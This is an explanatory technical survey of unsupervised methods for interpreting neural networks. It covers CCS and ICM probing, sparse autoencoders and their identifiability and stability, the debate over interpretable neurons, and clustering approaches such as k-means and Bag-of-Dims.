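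In a subtler version, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

CCS finds a direction that flips between the texts, and the researchers chose the name "truth" for it before the search began. The name may be right in a given case, but a low loss is not evidence that it is.

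### Prominence and how to reduce it

The result of the banana experiment is puzzling because both texts in a pair end with the same word, so "banana" itself does not flip and should not satisfy the constraint. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations of features as directions. One such combination, "banana with positive, or shed with negative", does flip.

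As a remedy, Laurito and colleagues propose grouping the pairs by the average of their two activations. Averaging cancels out truth, since one text is true and the other false, but keeps whatever the texts share, so the banana pairs and the shed pairs fall into separate clusters. The method then subtracts the average activations within each cluster instead of over the whole dataset. With distracting words in the prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on the true labels. Laurito and colleagues also tried to reproduce the experiment with Alice's implied opinions on three models, but ordinary CCS stayed accurate. They acknowledge that their remedy cannot separate a model's own knowledge from its representation of someone else's beliefs, since a simulated character's beliefs are also consistent and also flip between the two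 texts of a pair.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on each term of the CCS loss separately. On five datasets where CCS performs well, with accuracies of 87% to 100%, the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%, while the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%. The stated purpose of the confidence term was to prevent answers of 0.5, but it also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Most of the success of CCS therefore seems to come from finding directions of high variation rather than from enforcing logical consistency. This fits an earlier result from Burns and colleagues, who reached 70.1%, nearly as good as CCS, by simply taking the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations.

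Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS loss with a calculation that finds directions where the two activations of a pair cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary in that direction. It gives the same answer on every run, whereas the accuracy of CCS changed by ten points or more on some datasets depending on the random starting values. The pairs in those datasets did not isolate a single feature. The calculation also returns a list of directions, each with a number for how consistently the activations flip along it, so an analyst can see when there are several candidates, but not which one represents truth.

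Farquhar and colleagues doubt Burns's suggestion that truth-like features might be few enough to list and check one by one. A model trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, so the list could be long.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went back from activations to outputs. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses a language model to label a whole dataset at once, and looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

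U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each example's label when shown all the other examples with their labels. It is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can pick up. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both marked correct, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without the I(D) penalty, the search can end with the same label on every example, which is perfectly predictable but useless.

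Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. At each step, the model labels an example given the other labels, and the algorithm fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, the algorithm sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score so that it can recover from a bad start.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels and compared the results with those from other sources of labels. GSM8K contains school maths solutions to mark as right or wrong, TruthfulQA contains answers to questions that invite misconceptions, and Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot replies to rank. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The CCS column is for a probe, with no fine-tuning.

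| Dataset | CCS | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (true answers) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (true answers) |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human annotators) |

The method also worked on a task that people do badly. Human judges shown two blog posts picked the one by a male author 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%, the same accuracy as training on the true answers. The researchers also used ICM labels to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

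For interpreting a network, the useful product of ICM is its labels, because one could train an ordinary probe on them. An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that these labels follow the model's own version of the concept and that their errors are not just noise. They made other sets of labels with the same accuracy but with randomly placed errors, and these worked worse as examples in a prompt.

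Like CCS, ICM can only recover a pattern that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues designed a test to make ICM fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: coherent answers are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model, so methods like ICM favour whatever that model already makes likely.

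### Later tests

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, asked how much of this needs ICM. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones, so much of the improvement came from showing the model what the task looks like. Feeding the model's predictions back in as new examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Increasing the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000 improved fine-tuning on true labels by roughly ten points. The unsupervised methods tested gained less, and in most cases nothing.

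They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The check for contradictions used the true labels to force answers that were both true, or both false, to share a label, so one obviously false answer could determine the labels of all the others. Wen and colleagues report that dropping the check made their TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the leak probably explains only part of the 90.9%. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels climbed to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone with an answer key could stop at the peak, but the method is meant for cases where there is no key.

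All of these datasets were also convenient, with similar numbers of true and false examples, clear answers, and no feature more prominent than the right one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these conveniences one at a time. They tested CCS, several other probes, and a less computationally demanding substitute for ICM that had produced similarly accurate labels. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled statements, such as comparisons of numbers, in the hope that the probes would transfer to harder questions.

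When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The loss seems to grow with how prominent the distraction is to the model. In a search for malicious computer commands where at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, the probe trained on easy statements reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger of two models, and no other method exceeded 0.75. When the researchers mixed maths with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods' confidence scores were about as high on the opinions as on the maths.

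The clearest case of a wrong name came from a collection of public statements, each labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. Although the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were probes that combined many directions of high variation, which did not reliably solve the other problems. An analyst who saw only the prompt and the methods' labels would have called the result "factually correct". Canavan and colleagues could detect the error because both sets of existing labels were available, but the same error would go unnoticed on questions that nobody can answer.

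## Sparse dictionaries learned from activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct a network's activations from a few directions at a time, so it doesn't need the labels or logical rule that a probe does. Researchers hope that each direction in its dictionary will be one of the network's own features, which someone can then name.

Anthropic (2023) argued for studying units other than individual neurons, which it described as a poor unit for human understanding. Early dictionaries for small language models included directions that responded to DNA sequences and to legal terminology. Researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

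### Encoder, dictionary and penalty

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each direction in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then multiplies each direction, called an atom, by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

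The atoms d_1 to d_m form the dictionary, and b_dec is a learned constant. The dictionary usually has many more atoms than the activation has numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 atoms for activations of 2,304 numbers.

With so many atoms, rebuilding an activation is easy unless something limits how many the SAE may use. The classic design therefore minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the activations:

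‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together, without labels. The atoms must have length 1, because otherwise training could double their lengths and halve all the strengths, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

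The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it rewards smaller strengths even when the same atoms stay active. Suppose an activation consists of a single atom at strength 1, and λ is 0.2. The loss at strength z is then (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 0.9. Several newer designs limit the number of active atoms instead. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some activations can use more atoms than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to rebuild the activation at several dictionary sizes, one nested inside another.

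### The "red square" problem

Suppose a layer represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square produces the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with one atom for each feature reconstructs this activation using both atoms at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A dictionary with the diagonal atom (0.71, 0.71) needs only that atom, at strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty. The training objective therefore favours a "red square" atom, even though the network represents two separate features.

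The diagonal atom does worse on other inputs. A red circle produces (1, 0), since this layer has no number for circles. The closest the diagonal atom can get is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5. If the dictionary has room for only two atoms and one of them is "red square", it will rebuild either red circles or blue squares badly. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the same argument about someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree on its own, this person would also need a word such as "nosidewalk", and would then have as many words as someone who uses "tree" and "sidewalk".

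That argument depends on the dictionary being small. With three atoms, the classic objective is lowest when the dictionary contains "red", "square" and "red square", because each kind of input can then be reconstructed exactly with the smallest sparsity penalty. TopK doesn't remove the incentive to combine features, since a combined atom frees one of the k places for something else. And if red and square always occur together, the objective doesn't favor separating them even in a small dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together.

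### When the true concepts can be recovered

Concepts are identifiable if unlimited activations would determine them uniquely, apart from trivial differences such as their order. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Chandler Squires and Pradeep Ravikumar work out when this holds. In their framework, an explanation of a network's activations consists of how often each concept occurs and how the concepts produce activations.

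Their simplest example is a layer with only two possible states, u and v, each occurring half the time. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one of which always produces u and the other always v. Another is that concept A occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept B occurs a quarter of the time and always produces v. This also gives u half the time, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½. Under the first explanation, v always indicates the same concept, while under the second, it is equally likely to indicate A or B. More data would not show which explanation is right, because both predict that u and v occur equally often.

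Squires and Ravikumar rule out such cases by assuming that all candidate explanations share one source of randomness. For example, each might combine the concepts without losing information and then add the same kind of noise. Any two explanations that fit the activations then contain the same information about the concepts, so each can be translated into the other.

The translation might still scramble the concepts, so the analyst needs further assumptions about how the concepts combine and how they are distributed. The analyst can then recover the concepts up to the translations that both kinds of assumption allow. If concepts combine by adding directions, the translation has to be linear. If they are also independent and follow identical bell curves, every rotation is possible, which is why size and brightness could not be told apart from their mixtures. If they are independent but do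 not follow bell curves, the analyst can recover them up to reordering and rescaling.

Peng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sparse dictionaries. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K true features, drawn from a set of M. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with enough variety in the strengths, and that no small group of directions is close to redundant. Under these assumptions, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K atoms per activation, and one with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K atoms for some activations. An exact dictionary with M atoms and at most K active must be the true one.

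These are strong assumptions. In real text, most combinations of several dozen features never occur. The ban on redundancy also applies to rival dictionaries, so it excludes one containing "red", "square" and "red square", because the third atom is a combination of the other two. An ordinary SAE has no such restriction. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise concludes that the usual assumptions do not guarantee a unique dictionary.

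### Good reconstruction without the right features

Researchers can test SAEs on activations whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active at once, so both settings matched the way the data was made.

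When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

In a second version, a few features were common and most were rare, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In this test, the most common 9% of features accounted for nearly 60% of all occurrences, so a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

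The true features, at the right strengths, would have rebuilt these activations perfectly, so a score of 0.71 left plenty of room for improvement. With a real network, nobody knows what score the true features would get, so an analyst can't tell whether 0.71 is close to the best possible score or far below it.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on activations from two real language models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3 8B. Since the true features of these models are unknown, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. One version kept its atoms fixed at random directions, and another kept the encoder's directions fixed. A third let the atoms learn, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. The partly random versions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones:

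| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability test measures how well a language model's description of an atom predicts when the atom is active. Sparse probing measures how well a few atoms predict a known concept. Causal editing uses atoms to change one attribute, such as a city's country, and checks that other attributes stay the same.

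These comparison SAEs still learn a good deal. When the atoms are fixed, the encoder can learn when to use each one. A minimum similarity of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The results make high scores on these tests weak evidence that an atom is a feature of the network. But because the comparison SAEs can learn this much, the results don't show that ordinary SAEs find nothing real.

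Another comparison applies an ordinary SAE to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues as evidence that SAEs can produce plausible explanations of such networks. (The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to respond to social emotions.) A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input. An SAE could therefore find a direction that is active whenever the text mentions a court. The label "legal terminology" would describe those texts fairly without being evidence that the network had learned anything about law.

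### Whether another run finds the same atoms

If an SAE recovers the network's own features, another SAE trained on the same network should find them too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2 2B, only 2% of the atoms at that size strictly matched an atom in the reference dictionary. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Interpretability scores did not rise consistently with more data and sometimes fell.

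Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries would eventually agree under four conditions. The SAEs must have the same objective, their data must represent the same distribution, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique. More data can help with the second and third conditions but not the fourth, because several dictionaries can be equally good even with unlimited data.

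Earlier studies changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different seeds learn substantially different features from the same data. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the atoms that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and lie within subspaces that recur from run to run. Two runs might produce the same plane, for example, but different axes within it. An analyst could then trust the plane but should be wary of naming either axis.

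Designs differ in how stable they are, and the one that reconstructs best may not be the most stable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the MP-SAE design explained 96% of the variance but scored 0.51 on one measure of agreement between seeds, while the classic ReLU design explained 84% and scored 0.82. The gap was much smaller on a second measure of agreement, where MP-SAE scored 0.84 and ReLU scored 0.90.

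### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation for these differences, suggesting that networks do have a fixed set of true, or "atomic", features and that SAEs recover the most common ones first. If so, larger dictionaries should keep the features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. Two dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both texts.

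Their theorem, the recovery principle, guarantees that a dictionary with m atoms contains a good approximation of feature i whenever

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

Here p_i is the share of inputs in which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all the features after the m most common, and C is a constant. If the shares fall in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. With C equal to 1, the theorem would guarantee that a dictionary of 10,000 atoms contains only about the 100 most common features. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

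The theorem also requires any two features to occur separately often enough, the limit on active atoms to be set correctly, and the reconstruction error to be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. This last condition helps reconcile the theory with the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues. The true features in those tests allowed perfect reconstruction, but the three designs that failed when all features were equally common fell far short of it. Peng and colleagues used TopK, the design that succeeded in those tests. When the features differed in frequency, the SAEs found the most common ones, as the theory predicts.

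Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for tasks such as search. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 atoms, on 90 million texts.

The first prediction was that many atoms in small dictionaries would reappear in all the larger ones. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger dictionaries. More common features were more likely to persist.

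The researchers trained dictionaries on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it, to test whether the dictionaries would overlap. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had a match in another collection's dictionary. For principal component analysis, the median share with a match was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similarity between the collections does not fully explain the overlap.

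The third prediction was about broad features, which earlier studies had found often split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In a 512-atom dictionary, for example, one atom for inputs starting with "a" was active on 96% of those starting with "ab". At 2,048 atoms, "ab" had its own atom, and the general atom was active on only 24% of these inputs. Peng and colleagues predicted that the broad feature would return alongside the narrower ones in a large enough dictionary, and recovery of the "a" feature did fall and then rise again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many atoms at once as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active atoms causes much of the splitting.

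The same account explains why some atoms seem to have several unrelated meanings. One atom in a 4,096-atom dictionary was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise. Its direction was roughly a weighted sum of atoms in the 131,072-atom dictionary, which had separate atoms for the electrical device and the franchise. Someone labelling the smaller dictionary might have looked for a deep connection between these subjects, but they shared an atom because the dictionary was too small to separate them.

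This is good evidence that SAEs find something stable. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a match is much closer than chance but not exact. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the direction. Text-generating models, on which Korznikov and Ghosh and their colleagues got less encouraging results, may behave differently from embedding models.

Structure that recurs across models tends to be easier to name. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 162 image models by 50 dimensions, found with a form of matrix factorisation instead of SAEs. People could find no meaning in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least across models, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Untrained networks had almost nothing in common with the others. However, the dimensions specific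 to one model mattered as much as the shared ones for describing which images that model represents as similar. An analyst who kept only the recurring dimensions would get clearer labels, but might discard whatever is unusual about an unfamiliar network.

### The dispute over neurons

Researchers trained SAEs mainly because individual neurons seemed unreadable. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is only one possible cause of it. Features could also be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, in which case a rotation would be enough to separate them.

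Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the early evidence, some of which he helped produce. He now thinks that design faults in InceptionV1, an early image network, made its later layers look incoherent, and that weak tools made the problem worse. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer became easy to interpret.

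For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons that branch out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

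The estimate depends on what counts as a single meaning. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and an analyst has to decide whether these are offshoots of the main meaning or separate meanings. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested neurons in another Qwen model more directly. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because an overly broad description could still pass. In a harder test, using the descriptions to simulate a switched-off neuron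 repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so they could read that vector with the Jacobian lens. In Llama-3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper (a password-cracking program).

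Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This claim differs from Cammarata's. A neuron that means one thing in legal texts and something unrelated in recipes would pass their test if it never contributes both meanings at once. The result makes neurons easier to interpret in context, but a neuron may still need more than one label.

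Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are about as sparse as SAE features for tracing which parts of a model produce an output. If so, one of the main practical reasons for learning a separate dictionary is weaker than it seemed.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), questions how sparse neurons are. It tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person could not read 286,000 labels for each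 token. The study did not test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results come from and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A description of a neuron should also be more informative than reading the prompt. These tests matter for unfamiliar networks, where ordinary examples may reveal little about what a neuron does in unusual cases.

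Neurons and SAEs are also often used on different parts of a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need to compress information, but not in the neurons. She thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs trained on the residual stream, so readable neurons would not make those SAEs redundant. Neurons could describe what a layer adds, but describing the accumulated state would still require breaking down a sum of many contributions, including those from attention, which moves information between positions.

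Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise SAEs, has shifted away from its long-term aim of breaking whole networks into interpretable components and towards work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Neurons already seem somewhat useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the target model, so two analysts who disagree about the "John" neuron are discussing the same object, whereas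 an atom from one SAE may have no counterpart in another.

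## Grouping inputs, neurons or states by similarity

A sparse dictionary describes each activation as a sum of directions. Clustering is a simpler way to find structure without labels. An algorithm sorts items into groups so that items in the same group are more alike than items in different groups. The items can be activations from different inputs, neurons that respond to the same inputs, weight changes that different examples would produce, or stretches of text that lead to the same predictions.

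### K-means on four reviews

K-means is one of the most widely used clustering algorithms. The analyst picks a layer, records its activation for each input, and chooses a measure of distance and a number of clusters, K. The algorithm starts with K points as centres and assigns every activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

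The restaurant-review network produced the activations (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 2) and (3, 3) for reviews with one, two, four and five stars. Suppose K is 2 and the starting centres are the one-star and five-star activations. The two-star review lies 1.41 from the one-star centre and 3.16 from the five-star centre, so it joins the one-star review's cluster. The four-star review joins the five-star review's cluster. The centres then move to (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 2.5), no review changes cluster, and the algorithm stops. An analyst might call the clusters "unhappy" and "happy".

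The clusters also depend on which distance is used. Cosine distance compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. Since (1, 1) and (3, 3) point the same way, the cosine distance between the angriest review and the most enthusiastic one is zero. With K = 2, these two share a cluster with the four-star review, and the two-star review is on its own.

The clusters can also depend on the starting centres. With K = 3 and the original distance, k-means puts the two unhappy reviews in different clusters if it starts from the one-, two- and five-star activations. If it starts from the one-, four- and five-star activations, it puts the two happy reviews in different clusters instead.

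### The same choices in real networks

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, compared distance measures in image classifiers. For a picture of people on a stage, the nearest neighbours by straight-line distance included a spider web and a dishrag. Cosine distance did better but still included a prayer rug. Their own measure, which counts the neurons that are on for one picture and off for the other, returned only people in stage-like places. This is a single example, but it shows that an analyst could label the same activation quite differently depending on the distance measure.

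The number of clusters affects how specific the labels are. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, sorted activations from two language models into about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters, using 100 million activations each time. Some clusters were narrow, such as one for the word "in", and others covered a broad theme such as films. Raising the number shifted Gemma-2 2B towards narrow clusters, while most of Llama-3.1 8B's stayed broad even at 32,000. Themes also spread over several clusters, so the number of clusters is not a count of the model's concepts. The researchers examined 670 clusters and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

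The right layer to cluster depends on the network. The category clusters that Doimo found in ResNet152 appeared only near the output. In a Vision Transformer, an image network with a different design, clusters formed more gradually and were already present in the middle layers.

### Neurons, gradients and predicted futures

To cluster neurons, an analyst records each neuron's activations over many inputs and groups the neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Doimo studied the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and found groups of neurons that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. These groups appeared only in networks that fitted their training data perfectly and were trained with a safeguard against overfitting. An analyst who finds such a group doesn't need to label each neuron separately. Switching off one neuron in the group may have little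 effect because the others carry the same information.

Chang and colleagues grouped neurons and inputs jointly. They took a picture's five to ten nearest neighbours and looked for neurons that were in the same state for all of them but usually in a different state for other pictures. One resulting group contained pictures of people holding a stick-like object, which came from different network categories, such as "oboe" and "stage". Requiring more neurons to match makes a group's concept narrower, while starting with more neighbours makes it broader.

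The gradient for one example gives, for each weight, how much the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly, so it shows which weights a prediction depends on. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) reasoned that two predictions that use the same internal mechanisms should have similar gradients. They took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted confidently and correctly, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the text. They computed a gradient for each token, scaled it to length 1, and measured the angle between every pair. They then sorted the tokens into 400 groups using spectral clustering, which treats similarities as links and cuts where the links are weak.

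In one group, the model was continuing numerical sequences, though the numbers differed. In most groups, the model predicted the same token, usually for a shared reason. Some groups made no obvious sense.

The method assumes that each prediction uses only one skill, which Michaud and colleagues consider unlikely. They also tested it on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, some much more common than others. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average, but cluster sizes did not follow the subtasks' true frequencies, so the size of a gradient cluster is a poor estimate of how often the network uses a skill.

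The 2025 paper *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* groups examples by how the model's error on them changes during training. It splits the error into contributions from different directions of weight change, and the resulting clusters correspond to grammatical constructions. One pair of clusters separates noun phrases that rename the noun before them from similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Clusters based on each example's total error showed sudden improvements only very early in training.

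Computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information about their past, groups histories into causal states. Two histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Suppose a source always produces a 0 after a 1, and picks either digit at random after a 0. The histories 0100 and 1010 belong to the same state because both end in 0. This source has two causal states, and the analyst can find them without choosing K. With real data, however, the analyst has to decide when two estimated sets of probabilities are close enough to count as equal.

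In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues looked for a related structure in trained networks. One of their data sources had three hidden states. An observer cannot see the current state but can work out the probability of each from the symbols so far. These three probabilities, called the belief state, determine every prediction and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this source, the possible points form a fractal. The researchers found a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's final residual-stream activations that closely resembled this fractal.

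This is strong evidence that the network organises histories by what they predict. But the fractal contains infinitely many belief states, many of them almost identical, so sorting the activations into ten clusters would impose boundaries that the network doesn't have. The researchers could calculate the correct beliefs because they had designed the source, but an analyst studying an unfamiliar network would have to compare histories using the network's own predictions.

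### Bag-of-Dims

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) describes Bag-of-Dims, a clustering method that requires no training or labels. It uses only whether each number in an activation is positive or negative. To justify this, the researchers replaced every number in the final activation with +1 or −1. In four language models, the original top prediction stayed among the five most likely tokens for 56% to 94% of prompts, compared with 0% when they shuffled the signs.

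The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on each token of its vocabulary separately. For every number in the activation, record whether it is above or below its average over the vocabulary.
2. Take one token as a seed and find the 60 tokens whose signs agree with it most.
3. Find the positions where no more than 60% of these neighbours share the seed's sign. Cluster the neighbours by their signs at those positions, using whichever number of clusters, up to ten, gives the most compact description.
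4. Discard clusters with fewer than eight members. Keep the others only if their shared pattern saves at least one bit per member compared with a random group of the same size.
5. Repeat this for every token, and merge two clusters if the members they share make up at least 90% of their combined membership.

For example, the neighbours of "France" include Paris, Rome, Spain, Germany and French words. Step 3 separates names for the French capital, such as "Paris" and "Parigi", from countries such as Spain and Italy. Each finished concept is a list of positions with an expected sign at each, and a token's score is the share of those signs it matches.

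The researchers applied the method to activations three quarters of the way through each model, and to the embedding table, which converts tokens into the numbers that enter the first layer. It produced the following numbers of concepts:

| Model | Embedding table | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 480,798 | 422,645 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 400,164 | 682,323 |
| Mistral 7B | 37,327 | 81,006 |
| Qwen3 32B | 140,500 | 286,123 |

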